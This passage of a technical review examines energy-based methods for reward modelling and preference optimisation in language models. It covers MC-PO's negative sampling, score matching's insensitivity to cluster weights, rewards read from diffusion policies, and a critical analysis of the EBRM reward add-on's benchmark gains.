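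| Mistral-7B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 42.01 ± 11.88 | 49.66 ± 0.34 | 39.88 ± 0.80 | 52.75 ± 2.00 | 52.90 ± 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval | 33.74 ± 2.51 | 29.10 ± 1.01 | 20.46 ± 0.36 | 35.84 ± 0.31 | 39.70 ± 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 60.25 ± 2.12 | 55.25 ± 0.60 | 53.36 ± 1.25 | 63.77 ± 0.81 | 64.21 ± 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval | 64.22 ± 1.01 | 65.28 ± 0.54 | 58.04 ± 0.42 | 66.90 ± 0.74 | 72.63 ± 0.21 |
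| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 75.88 ± 0.79 | 77.92 ± 1.78 | 72.40 ± 0.23 | 76.71 ± 0.24 | 77.71 ± 0.85 |

MC-PO beat all ten offline baselines in five of the six comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, it led DPO by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval, which is less than one standard deviation of DPO's runs, and by a more convincing 3.5 points on Arena-Hard. Its leads over DPO were much larger on Mistral, partly because DPO was unstable there. On Arena-Hard with Mistral, MC-PO led CPO, the best baseline, by 3.1 points.

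MC-PO uses the whole list of candidates, while a baseline uses one rejected response per prompt. To check whether this explained the gain, Zhuotong Chen and colleagues trained DPO on the preferred response paired with each of the others, which took four times as long. This version of DPO reached 34.18% and 59.62% on Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, still below MC-PO. MC-PO also took less time to train, since selecting negatives adds about 30% to DPO's training time.

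Using several negatives at once helped only when the kernel chose them.

| Negatives per prompt | AlpacaEval: random | AlpacaEval: MC-PO | Arena-Hard: random | Arena-Hard: MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.74 | 35.84 | 60.25 | 63.77 |
| 2 | 33.73 | 36.73 | 61.53 | 64.53 |
| 3 | 34.36 | 37.40 | 61.16 | 66.16 |

One variant of the kernel always chose the candidate with the highest weight, and another always chose the one with the lowest. The lowest-weight variant performed worse and varied more between runs. With five candidates, the highest-weight variant did as well as MC-PO. The experiment therefore supports using hard negatives but doesn't show that they must be drawn in exact proportion to exp(r̂). Removing highly ranked candidates lowered performance, and with a single candidate left the variants were identical.

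The advantage was also less consistent when the candidates were similar. In the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct experiment, where one model wrote all six candidates, MC-PO led DPO by 2.7 points on AlpacaEval but by only 0.8 on Arena-Hard, where CPO beat both. Zhuotong Chen and colleagues attribute this to the low diversity of the candidates, which gives the kernel few distinct options to select from.

In a noise test, each list also included a copy of the preferred response with two randomly chosen tokens swapped. When DPO was trained with this copy as the rejected response, its win rates fell to 1.08% and 3.17%. Because the two texts are almost identical, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Local chains over text could cause the same problem, since their short moves produce such near-copies.

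With the copy merely present among the candidates, DPO reached 23.62% and 50.51%, and MC-PO reached 28.98% and 58.09%. Compared with the clean data, MC-PO still lost 6.9 and 5.7 points, though less than DPO did. The paper's explanation is that MC-PO selects by log-probability and so avoids superficially similar copies. But the kernel's weights use the ratio of π_θ to π_ref, and swapping tokens makes a text improbable under both, so it is unclear why the kernel should avoid the copy.

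### The online version and its unbiased gradient

OnMC-PO divides training into three equal parts. At the start of each part, the current policy generates six responses per prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picks the best as y₀, and the kernel selects the negative from the other five.

The justification, familiar from ranking estimation, is that the estimate of ∇log Z_θ(x) is unbiased if y₀ comes from p_θ. Zhuotong Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the advantage of online training. But OnMC-PO doesn't meet this condition, because its y₀ is the best of six responses, the policy that generated them may be many updates old, and π_θ differs from p_θ unless β = 1 and μ = π_ref.

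Meeting the condition in full would stop training. The likelihood gradient also lowers the energy of the observed response, and if that response came from p_θ, the two terms would cancel on average. The policy learns because the larger model departs from the condition by selecting a response better than the policy's typical one.

Comparing OnMC-PO with online DPO, which picks its negatives at random, helps to separate the effect of fresh responses from that of hard negatives. On AlpacaEval, both methods reached 72.63%, up from 66.90% for offline MC-PO, so the gain came from the fresh responses. On Arena-Hard, OnMC-PO reached 77.71% and online DPO reached 73.28%, below offline DPO's 75.88%. Hard negatives therefore helped only on Arena-Hard, where offline CPO matched OnMC-PO's score.

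### A policy as the sampler

If the best noise distribution is the model's own, one can train a policy to imitate it. For β = 1, the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective is p_θ itself, so ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning against the current reward produces a sampler for the current energy-based model. Training alternates between two steps. The policy learns to earn a high reward, and the reward model then raises the reward of observed responses and lowers that of the policy's responses:

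∇E(x,y₀) − Σ_y π(y|x) ∇E(x,y).

This is the structure of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The 2016 paper *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* related it to adversarial training, with the policy as the generator and the energy as the discriminator. For a language model, the observed responses can be human-written and the negatives are the policy's responses to the same prompts, so nobody has to compare two responses.

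The policy finds the reward model's mistakes that a short chain would miss, because reinforcement learning searches for high rewards. In the toy case with r(D) = 5, suppose training has raised the policy's probability of D to 0.30. Eight samples from the policy then miss D 6% of the time, compared with 66% for eight samples from π_ref. Weighting the policy's samples in proportion to π_ref exp(r)/π can correct for the remaining difference between the policy and p_θ.

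The KL term is essential because, as Dai and Du explain, without the corresponding entropy term the sampler would put all its probability on the response with the lowest energy. With the true rewards in the toy case, it would always return C. The average update would then lower r(C) by 0.546η, making a correct model worse. Dai and Du note that entropy is hard to compute for many flexible generators, but a language model gives the log-probability of every response it writes, so its entropy can be estimated by averaging over samples.

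This approach requires a reinforcement learning run as part of training the reward model, and the accuracy of the energy depends on how well the policy searches. If the policy never generates a bad response that has low energy, no negative example will correct that energy.

A reward learned from demonstrations also differs from one learned from preferences, because it approaches log(p_d/π_ref), as in the residual model of Deng and colleagues. If people write A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, the rewards are 0.18, 0 and −0.41, so C ranks last even though it is the best response.

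## Score matching

Contrastive divergence draws negatives to estimate how log Z(x) changes with the parameters. Score matching uses no negatives and instead fits the slope of the log-density at the observed responses. In this literature, "score" means that slope, which is a vector, not the number a reward model outputs. The two methods are closely related. Vincent (2011) notes in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders* that score matching and certain forms of contrastive divergence both amount to running a chain from the data for a vanishingly short time.

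### Differentiating with respect to the response

Suppose for now that y is a vector of real numbers, such as an image or a robot's movement. The score of an energy-based model with β = 1 is

ψ_θ(y) = ∇_y log p_θ(y|x) = ∇_y log π_ref(y|x) − ∇_y E_θ(x,y).

The term −∇_y log Z_θ(x) is zero because Z_θ(x) is the same for every y. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proposed choosing θ to minimise the average squared distance between the model's score and that of the data distribution p_d:

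J(θ) = ½ ∫ p_d(y|x) ‖ψ_θ(y) − ∇_y log p_d(y|x)‖² dy.

Nobody knows ∇_y log p_d, but the formula can be rearranged to avoid it. When one expands the square, the data score appears together with θ only in the cross term, −∫ p_d ψ_θ · ∇_y log p_d dy. Since p_d ∇_y log p_d = ∇_y p_d, this equals −∫ ψ_θ · ∇_y p_d dy. Integration by parts moves the derivative onto ψ_θ, provided that p_d ψ_θ vanishes far from the origin, and gives

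J(θ) = ∫ p_d(y|x) Σᵢ [ ∂ψᵢ/∂yᵢ + ½ψᵢ² ] dy + constant.

This objective is an average over observed responses, and a program can compute it from the energy's first and second derivatives. The squared term is smallest when the log-density is flat at the data. The other term is smallest when the log-density curves sharply downwards there, so it favours peaks at the data.

For a Gaussian with mean zero and unknown variance v, ψ(y) = −y/v, and the loss is −1/v plus the average of y²/(2v²). The loss is lowest when v equals the average of y², which is also the maximum likelihood estimate. Without the first term, the best v would be infinite, just as it is when training drops Z from the likelihood. Hyvärinen shows that score matching and maximum likelihood give the same estimate for a Gaussian in any number of dimensions.

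He also proves that the estimator is consistent if the model is correct and has positive density everywhere, and the optimiser finds the global minimum. In simulations with four mixed signals and 500 to 16,000 observations, score matching had slightly larger errors than maximum likelihood. When the model assumed a slightly wrong distribution for the signals, score matching did slightly better.

### The denoising form

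Second derivatives are expensive for a large network, since the sum has one term per dimension of y. Vincent's denoising form avoids them by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to each observation, ỹ = y + τε, and minimising

the average of ‖ψ_θ(ỹ) + ε/τ‖².

The network is trained to predict −ε/τ, which points from the noisy observation ỹ back to the clean one. It receives ỹ but not ε, so its best prediction is the average of −ε/τ over all the clean observations that could have produced ỹ. This average is the score of the noisy data at ỹ. For instance, if the data follow a standard Gaussian, τ = 1 and ỹ = 2, the average clean value is 1, so the average target is 1 − 2 = −1. This is the slope at 2 of the log-density of the noisy data, which follow a Gaussian with variance 2.

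Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn scores at many noise levels in this way. But an energy trained at one noise level describes data with that much noise added, so τ must be small for the energy to describe the original data.

### Two clusters

Like the pairwise loss, the slope determines the energy only up to a constant for each prompt. In practice it may leave more undetermined. Consider two distributions, each a mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −5 and 5. The Gaussians have equal weight in the first distribution, and the left one has 90% of the weight in the second. The following values come from the formula for the score of such a mixture in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020).

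| y | Density, 50/50 | Score, 50/50 | Score, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.199 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −3 | 0.027 | −2.000 | −2.000 |
| −1 | 0.00007 | −4.000 | −4.000 |
| 0 | 0.0000015 | 0.000 | −4.000 |
| 1 | 0.00007 | 4.000 | 3.996 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The scores differ only around zero, and only about one observation in 30,000 lies between −1 and 1. But the two centres have equal energy in the first distribution, while in the second the left centre's energy is lower by log 9 ≈ 2.2, which means a 90% preference for it under the Bradley–Terry model.

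If the data are 50/50 and the model has 90/10, J is only about 0.000008 above its minimum. Misplacing one cluster by 0.01 raises J three times as much. The same wrong weights raise the maximum likelihood loss by 0.51 nats per observation. Even when the model reverses the order, with 10/90 for data that are 90/10, J rises by only about 0.00002. A reward model trained with score matching could therefore rank responses well within each cluster and still prefer the wrong cluster.

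Wenliang and Kanagawa prove that the penalty for wrong cluster weights goes to zero as the clusters separate, even when one of the clusters exists only in the model. If all the data lie in the left cluster and the model gives half its probability to a second cluster at 5, the penalty is about 0.00001. This is the same mistake about D as before, and score matching has no negatives that might reveal it.

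*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) had already described this weakness and suggested sorting the data into clusters, fitting a model to each, and weighting the models by the number of observations in each cluster. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) states the exact condition. If the possible observations form one connected region, J reaches its minimum only when the distributions agree, but if they form separate regions, other distributions reach it too. With Gaussian clusters the region is connected, so Hyvärinen's theorem holds, but benefiting from it takes an enormous amount of data.

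### What the blindness costs in data

Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, relate the amount of data that score matching needs to isoperimetry, which measures how narrow the bottlenecks in a distribution are. If a distribution splits into two large parts with very little probability along the border, it has poor isoperimetry, and score matching is substantially less efficient than maximum likelihood. The same bottlenecks slow down a Markov chain that moves in small steps, so score matching also does poorly on distributions where short chains fail.

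In the two-cluster example, suppose the weight is the only unknown and its true value is one half. The standard large-sample formulas then give the size of the effect, measured as how many observations score matching needs for each one that maximum likelihood needs.

| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Observations needed, relative to maximum likelihood |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 140 |
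| 8 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 600,000 |

The penalty is tolerable at a distance of four, and there is none for a single Gaussian. However, the comparison ignores the computing time that maximum likelihood requires for Z.

### Filling the gap with noise

The usual remedy is to add noise so that some data fall between the clusters. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 5 makes the clusters overlap and raises the loss for fitting a 90/10 mixture to 50/50 data roughly 800-fold, from 0.000008 to about 0.0065. Qin and Risteski prove in *Fit like You Sample* that, for mixtures of Gaussians with a shared covariance, training over a range of noise levels requires a number of observations that grows only polynomially with the dimension, the spread of the centres and the extreme eigenvalues of the covariance.

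The noise level has to suit the distance between clusters. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, for data that mix two linear relationships, the training signal for the mixing weights vanishes at any fixed noise level as the relationships grow further apart. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) warns that this insensitivity to the weights may persist when a loss averages over noise levels, because the clusters are still separate at some of them. It also shows that matching second derivatives doesn't help.

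Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, explain why diffusion models often get the weights right anyway. They define a sensitivity index for a weight γ* as the smallest value, over all other weights γ, of

(loss averaged over noise levels) / (γ − γ*)².

The squared error in the learned weight is at most the loss divided by this index. The index has a proven lower bound for Gaussian mixtures in any dimension, so a small loss guarantees accurate weights there. On real data, the index predicted how accurately trained models recovered the weights. Poorly chosen noise levels lowered the index, and the models then gave some clusters too much weight.

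These results concern samples. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and passes through every noise level, so it settles the balance between clusters early, at high noise, where the scores are informative about it. A reward model has to assign a number to a clean response, using the energy at almost no noise. If the energy function takes the noise level as an input, only the low-noise part of the loss trains that number directly, and that part hardly depends on the clusters' relative weights. Shared parameters may carry information about the weights from high noise to low noise, but the loss doesn't require it. *When Scores Learn Geometry* makes the compatible point that the low-noise score contains far more information about where the data lie than about how probability is spread among them.

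Zhang and colleagues instead fill the gap by mixing the data with samples from a broad known density m. They fit an energy-based model to the mixture, then subtract m. With 80% real data in the mixture, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model fell from 3.52 to 0.17 on four Gaussian clusters, and from 0.22 to 0.01 on three concentric circles. Subtracting m requires computing Z once after training. They did this by numerical integration in two dimensions, which isn't possible for data with as many dimensions as text.

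### Sequences of tokens

A sentence has no gradient, because there is nothing between one token and the next in the vocabulary. Hyvärinen (2007) acknowledged that the basic method needs a differentiable density and proposed a related one for binary variables, known as ratio matching. It and its successors replace the slope with a comparison between a sequence y and its neighbours, the sequences y′ that differ from it in one position. For an energy-based model the ratio of their probabilities is

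ρ = p_θ(y′|x)/p_θ(y|x) = [π_ref(y′|x)/π_ref(y|x)] exp(E_θ(x,y) − E_θ(x,y′)),

and Z(x) cancels. Let ρ* be the same ratio in the data distribution. The losses for one neighbour are as follows.

| Method | Loss for one neighbour |
|---|---|
| Ratio matching | [ρ/(1+ρ) − ρ*/(1+ρ*)]² |
| Concrete score matching | (ρ − ρ*)² |
| Score entropy | ρ − ρ* log ρ + ρ*(log ρ* − 1) |

Ratio matching, concrete score matching and score entropy are all zero when the model's ratio ρ = p(y′)/p(y) equals the data's ratio ρ* = p_d(y′)/p_d(y). Ratio matching compares the probabilities of choosing y′ over y, so it resembles a pairwise loss in which the observed sequence is the winner and an edited copy is the loser. Concrete score matching compares the ratios directly, so a few very large ones can dominate the sum. Score entropy grows without limit as a predicted ratio approaches zero, which keeps the predictions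 of an unconstrained network positive, though ratios computed from an energy function are always positive anyway. A rearrangement like Hyvärinen's removes the unknown ρ* from all three losses, because p_d(y) ρ* = p_d(y′) and a sum weighted by p_d(y′) can be estimated by averaging over observed sequences y′.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, a response of 100 tokens has about five million neighbours, meaning responses that differ from it in one token. Some diffusion language models are trained with score entropy, and their networks predict the ratios for all these single-token changes in one pass. A reward network gives one number per response, so it would need a separate evaluation for every neighbour, and in practice training would have to sample a few. Most of the sampled neighbours would be the original response with one token changed for the worse. Learning to distinguish them from the original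 teaches the model about fluency, which π_ref already covers, and very little about which of two coherent answers is better.

Score matching for discrete data is also insensitive to the relative weights of widely separated modes. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) tested a discrete version of Hyvärinen's objective on count data from mixtures of two Poisson distributions. The objective identified the correct weight when the two distributions overlapped, but was almost constant across weights when they were far apart. Coherent arguments for "yes" and "no" are far apart in the same sense, because a chain of small edits can hardly connect them.

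Another option is to add noise to token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. But the embeddings of real texts are isolated points, so a little noise turns each text into a small, separate cluster. The score there points toward the nearest text but doesn't indicate how probable that text is. The energy of an actual response is therefore again hardest to learn at the low noise level where one would evaluate it. Encoding a whole response as a single vector could bring similar answers closer together, but the energy would then describe a density over vectors rather than a distribution over texts.

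No published reward model for text seems to have been trained with ratio matching, concrete score matching or score entropy, or by score matching on embeddings. The applications of score matching to rewards and preferences are in continuous spaces.

### A reward from a diffusion policy

Robots that learn from demonstrations often use a diffusion model as their policy. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, show how to read a reward from one. They assume that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where Q is the value of the action including future rewards, and α is a temperature. The score with respect to the action is then ∇_a Q(s,a)/α, so an energy trained by denoising satisfies

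E(s,a) = −Q(s,a)/α + c(s).

The state plays the role of the prompt in a language model, and c(s) is the usual free constant. An ordinary diffusion policy outputs a vector at each point, and these vectors need not be the gradient of any function. Adding them up along a loop of actions could therefore give a preference for a over b, b over c, and c over a. EnergyFlow rules out such cycles by training a network with a single output and differentiating it to get the vectors.

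As a policy, EnergyFlow succeeded on an average of 93.8% of attempts across five simulated RoboMimic tasks, compared with 91.2% for a standard diffusion policy. On five Meta-World tasks, EnergyFlow averaged 92.5% and the diffusion policy averaged 90.7%. To test the reward, Ji and colleagues used it to train new agents by reinforcement learning on two of the RoboMimic tasks.

The raw energy worked poorly. Agents improved and then stopped early, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the reward favouring common states over progress towards the goal. They then subtracted a baseline for each state:

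r̃(s,a) = average of E(s,a′) over random actions a′ − E(s,a),

with 16 random actions drawn from a standard Gaussian. This centred reward brought agents close to the success rate of those trained on a detailed hand-made reward. Adding a signal for completing the task worked best of all.

The constant matters here because a robot's actions determine which states it visits next. The robot can raise its total reward by steering towards states with a high offset, even if it chooses badly once there. A language model that answers a single prompt cannot do this, and similar centring did harm in *Poolwise*. Ji and colleagues describe centring as basing the reward on transitions between states, but the formula contains only one state and one action. Removing an arbitrary offset is a simpler explanation of the gain.

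Their guarantee for the order of actions assumes that the error in the score is at most η everywhere. The error in the energy gap between two actions is then at most η times the distance between them. They call this assumption mild, but training does not ensure it, because training controls only the average error at the data. In the two-cluster example, the average loss is 0.000008, but the error near the midpoint is 5. Where experts have two distinct ways of doing a task, the energy may therefore not show which they prefer.

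Computing the reward at a higher noise level didn't help either. With actions scaled to a standard deviation of 1, agents given the same amount of training on one task succeeded 95.3% of the time when the energy came from a noise level of about 0.01, and 72.6% of the time at about 0.3.

### Densities from comparisons

Score methods can also learn from pairwise choices. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) want to recover an expert's beliefs, for example about which settings of a learning algorithm will work well, as a probability density p. The expert sees two candidates drawn from a known distribution and picks the more plausible one, following the Bradley–Terry model with log p as the reward.

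A density fitted to the winners understates the differences, just as the full likelihood does when a developer trains it on winning responses. Mikkola and colleagues derive an exact correction. If the candidates are drawn uniformly and p_w is the density of the winners, then

∇ log p(y) = t(y) ∇ log p_w(y).

With the standard Bradley–Terry model, t(y) is the average of P divided by the average of P(1 − P), where P is the probability that y beats a random opponent. For example, t(y) would be 10 if y beat every opponent with probability 0.9, and 1.1 if that probability were 0.1. The winners' density is therefore most compressed among the best candidates, and a single temperature for the whole space can't correct this compression.

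The method trains a diffusion model on winners and losers, estimates t(y), and generates samples with the corrected score. It first fits a network with the ordinary pairwise loss to estimate t(y). That network already ranks the candidates, so the score-based part adds a way to sample from p but does not improve the ranking. Comparisons reduce score matching's insensitivity to cluster weights, because one of two poor candidates has to win, which leaves some winners in the gaps between clusters.

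Mikkola and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts in up to 16 dimensions, with 1,000 comparisons per dimension. They compared it with an earlier method based on normalising flows, another kind of generative model. The table gives the Wasserstein distance from the true density, where lower is better.

| Target | Flow | Constant correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents, 2 dimensions | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
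| Gaussian, 4 dimensions | 6.12 | 1.69 | 1.40 |
| Gaussian mixture, 10 dimensions | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Gaussian, 16 dimensions | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The gains were large in low dimensions and small in 16 dimensions. On the ten-dimensional mixture, the full correction did worse than the constant one. On a second measure, which compares one variable at a time, it also did worse than the flow. Mikkola and colleagues attribute such failures to overestimates of t(y). They also ran the method on 220 comparisons about houses in California made by Claude 3 Haiku, and the recovered beliefs resembled real housing data.

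They suggest that with candidates from a pretrained generative model, the same approach would give a reward model, trained on one person's choices, whose reward is the density p(y|x). They didn't test this. They warn that sharp estimates become nearly impossible when p covers a much smaller region than the candidates, and that high dimensions make this worse.

Direct score preference optimisation (DSPO) applies score matching to preference training for image diffusion models. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of preferred images is proportional to p(y|x) P(preferred | x,y), so its score is

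∇_y log p(y|x) + ∇_y log P(preferred | x,y).

DSPO fine-tunes a pretrained image model to match the sum of its original score and a term that pushes towards images that people like. This keeps the loss in the same form as in pretraining. The result is an image generator, and any reward is implicit, as in DPO.

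## Energy models over reward values

The Energy-Based Reward Model (EBRM) of Lochab and Zhang defines a probability distribution over the rewards a single response might deserve. Its normalising constant is therefore an integral over the real numbers, rather than a sum over texts as in the models discussed so far.

### From one reward to a curve

EBRM is an add-on to a finished reward model, whose weights stay frozen. This base model turns a prompt and response into an embedding e (512 numbers in the smallest version) and then into a reward r. A small extra network takes the embedding and any candidate reward, and returns an energy E_θ(e,r) that should be low when the candidate suits the response:

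p_θ(r|e) = exp(−E_θ(e,r)) / ∫ exp(−E_θ(e,r′)) dr′.

Training has five steps.

1. Run the base model on its own preference data and record each response's embedding and reward.
2. Drop the pairs in which the rejected response has the higher reward, about 25% of the data.
3. Add random noise to each remaining reward r, giving a positive r₀ = r + v, where v is Gaussian with variance βσ².
4. Draw 768 negatives, r₁ to r₇₆₈, from a Gaussian p_N centred on r with standard deviation σ.
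5. Train the extra network to pick the positive out of the list.

The loss for one response is

L = −log [ exp(−E_θ(e,r₀)) / p_N(r₀|r) ] + log Σ_{m=0}^{768} [ exp(−E_θ(e,r_m)) / p_N(r_m|r) ].

The formula is the ranking form of noise-contrastive estimation, although Lochab and Zhang describe it as binary classification. They use σ = 3.5 and β = 0.1.

At test time, the method uses gradient ascent to search for the reward with the highest probability, taking up to 50 steps and shrinking the step size whenever a step does not increase the probability. It starts from the base model's reward if that lies between −2 and 2. Otherwise, it starts from a random point in that range so that a badly calibrated reward does not constrain the search.

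The noise in step 3 comes from computer vision. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Model for Regression* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and colleagues, 2020) called the method NCE+ and used it to predict the boxes that people draw around objects in images. Hand-drawn boxes are usually slightly off, and the noise trains the model to treat nearby boxes as plausible too. The noise made almost no difference on synthetic data with exact labels, and it raised average precision on object detection from 39.5% to 39.7%. A reward model's errors are more systematic than those of a person drawing boxes. If it overrates every long answer, noise centred on its rewards leaves that bias in place.

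### An integral that fits on a grid

Lochab and Zhang chose a contrastive loss because their early experiments with maximum likelihood, which used importance sampling to estimate the normalizing constant, were unstable or performed worse. But that constant is an integral over only one dimension, the reward. Gustafsson, Danelljan and colleagues had already noted in *Energy-Based Models for Deep Probabilistic Regression* (2019) that finite approximations, including grids, work for targets with few dimensions. EBRM already evaluates the extra network at 769 rewards per response. If these were spread evenly from −15 to 15, they would be 0.04 apart, which is close enough to compute the integral of a smooth curve almost exactly with about the same amount of computation.

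The 2020 comparison by Gustafsson and colleagues also gives little reason to expect likelihood to fail here. They trained energy-based models on two synthetic problems with a one-dimensional target and measured the KL divergence between the true and learned densities.

| Training method | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, importance sampling | 0.062 |
| NCE+ | 0.066 |
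| Ranking noise-contrastive estimation | 0.068 |
| Contrastive divergence, 256 steps | 0.106 |
| Denoising score matching | 0.395 |
| Contrastive divergence, 16 steps | 0.449 |
| Score matching | 0.781 |
| Contrastive divergence, 1 step | 0.865 |

The importance-sampled likelihood did as well as the contrastive losses when it had enough samples. It did much worse with few samples, and some of those runs failed numerically on object detection. Contrastive divergence needed 256 steps to come close, and training then took about 67 times as long as with NCE+. This ranking of methods applies to densities over a number or a box, and is weak evidence about densities over texts.

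A grid would also help at test time. Gradient ascent finds a local peak that depends on where it starts, which is why Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön trained a second network to propose likely values in *Learning Proposals for Practical Energy-Based Regression* (2021). Weighted samples from that network give the energy-based model's mean and variance without a starting guess. When there is only a single number to predict, one can instead evaluate the whole curve on a grid and take its highest point or its mean.

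### Results from 44 million to 8 billion parameters

The main experiments use a very small, 44-million-parameter base model made from a Pythia language model and trained on the AlpacaFarm preference data. Besides RewardBench, Lochab and Zhang tested on the Reward Model Benchmark (RMB), which covers harmlessness and helpfulness. Its best-of-N test requires the model to rank the best response above all the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes the average of three separately trained reward models as a further comparison.

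| Test | Base model | Three-model average | EBRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB, harmlessness, pairs | 52.14 | 52.41 | 58.11 |
| RMB, harmlessness, best of N | 36.75 | 35.48 | 39.39 |
| RMB, helpfulness, pairs | 48.64 | 48.29 | 52.97 |
| RMB, helpfulness, best of N | 33.11 | 31.39 | 33.44 |
| RMB, overall | 42.66 | 41.89 | 45.98 |
| RewardBench, chat | 81.01 | 82.96 | 78.21 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 31.03 | 31.69 | 35.53 |
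| RewardBench, safety | 40.89 | 41.12 | 42.43 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 67.47 | 64.45 | 68.47 |
| RewardBench, overall | 55.10 | 55.06 | 56.16 |

The six-point gain on harmlessness is the most convincing, because that test has about 7,000 pairs. The loss on chat is 10 pairs out of 358. Lochab and Zhang suggest that chat preferences are more subjective, and note that other methods have shown a similar drop. They chose σ and β by their effect on RewardBench, so part of the one-point gain there may come from tuning on the test.

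The extra network has about a million parameters and took under eight minutes to train. Running RewardBench took 22 seconds with the base model, 43 with EBRM and 65 with the three-model ensemble.

An appendix repeats the comparison with larger base models.

| Base model | RMB: base | RMB: EBRM | RewardBench: base | RewardBench: EBRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 44 million | 42.66 | 45.98 | 55.10 | 56.16 |
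| Pythia, 1.3 billion | 38.77 | 41.12 | 58.18 | 59.13 |
| Pythia, 2.6 billion | 40.13 | 42.63 | 57.02 | 58.22 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 66.69 | 66.86 | 93.14 | 93.43 |

Skywork is the only strong reward model among the four, and EBRM barely changes it. The largest gain, on hard chat, is about five pairs out of 456. For Skywork, Lochab and Zhang rescaled the rewards to between −4 and 4 and started every search from a random point between −1 and 1. They also used different training lengths and step sizes for the two benchmarks. The small gains on Skywork are therefore weak evidence that the method helps a good reward model.

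### What a perfect fit would return

EBRM learns from the base model's rewards, so it is not obvious why it should improve on them. The base reward is a linear function of the embedding, so each embedding has exactly one reward. Given an embedding, the positives follow a Gaussian centred on its base reward, with variance 0.1 × 3.5² = 1.225. A network that fitted the positives perfectly would learn this Gaussian, whose peak is the base reward.

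Suppose the base model gives D, the worst response in the toy case, a reward of 5 instead of −1. Since 5 is outside the range from −2 to 2, the search starts at a random point, say 0. On the perfectly fitted curve, with the paper's initial step size of 0.5, it reaches 4.97 after ten steps, which nearly restores the base model's mistaken reward. Preference probabilities hardly change either. If we draw a reward for each of two responses from their Gaussians, the response with the higher base reward gets the higher draw with a probability within about two percentage points of the base model's Bradley–Terry probability.

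The width of the curve is also mostly an artefact of the training recipe. Lochab and Zhang report that the learned distributions are wider where preferences are more ambiguous. On one subset from each RewardBench category, the average variance was 3.14 for chat, 1.86 for safety, 1.58 for reasoning and 1.18 for hard chat. The hard chat figure is almost exactly the variance of the added noise, and those for safety and reasoning are not far above it. Chat has a clearly higher variance, perhaps because its preferences are ambiguous, but an embedding unlike those in training could also give a wide curve.

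So any improvement has to come from places where the extra network does not reproduce the base model. There are several candidates.

Preference labels enter most clearly through filtering, since the targets are otherwise the base model's outputs. Filtering removes the examples that the base model got wrong but doesn't replace their rewards with correct ones. A smooth network may then fill in rewards for similar inputs from neighbouring examples that the base model got right. The dropped pairs also contain the most new information about the base model's mistakes. A natural baseline would be to retrain a small network on the same embeddings with the ordinary pairwise loss, which would use those pairs.

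The extra network also uses dropout, which randomly switches off half of its units during training, and activation functions that flatten out for large inputs. Both could pull extreme rewards towards the middle. The added noise can't do this alone because it is symmetric around the base reward.

The search's starting point can also affect the final reward. If the base rewards are roughly normal, with the mean of 0.62 and standard deviation of 2.31 that Lochab and Zhang report for the training data, about 40% of searches start at random. With the same range, the figure would be about 62% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose rewards are more spread out. A random start wouldn't matter on a well-fitted curve, but on a flat one the search may stop near where it began, making the final reward partly random.

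Randomness can look like an improvement, because the base models do worse than chance on hard chat and safety. Shuffling some of their answers would raise accuracy there and lower it on chat. Across the three Pythia models, EBRM moves nine of the twelve RewardBench category results towards 50%. The other three, all in reasoning, gain between 0.2 and 1.0 points. On harmlessness pairs, however, the base models start at or just above 50%, and EBRM moves all three further up. Shuffling can't explain those gains, so the learned energies must contain some useful information.

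In eight examples in the paper's appendix, the base model prefers the rejected response and EBRM reverses the order. The average reward falls from 5.4 to 4.5 for the chosen responses and from 8.6 to 2.0 for the rejected ones. All sixteen base rewards are above 2, so every search started from a random value. In one pair, EBRM lowered the chosen response's reward from 8.65 to 7.22 and the rejected response's from 8.73 to 2.60, a separation that clipping high rewards would not have produced.

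One possible explanation is that the network recognises responses that resemble preferred ones. The paper describes a training set with both chosen and rejected responses, but its pseudocode draws batches only from the chosen ones. If the actual code does the same, the energy would be well shaped for embeddings like those of preferred responses. The search would then climb back towards the base reward for those embeddings, but might stall at a low value for others. That would be a useful safeguard, but it is different from modelling uncertainty in human preferences. The examples are also selected, so they don't show how often the method works.

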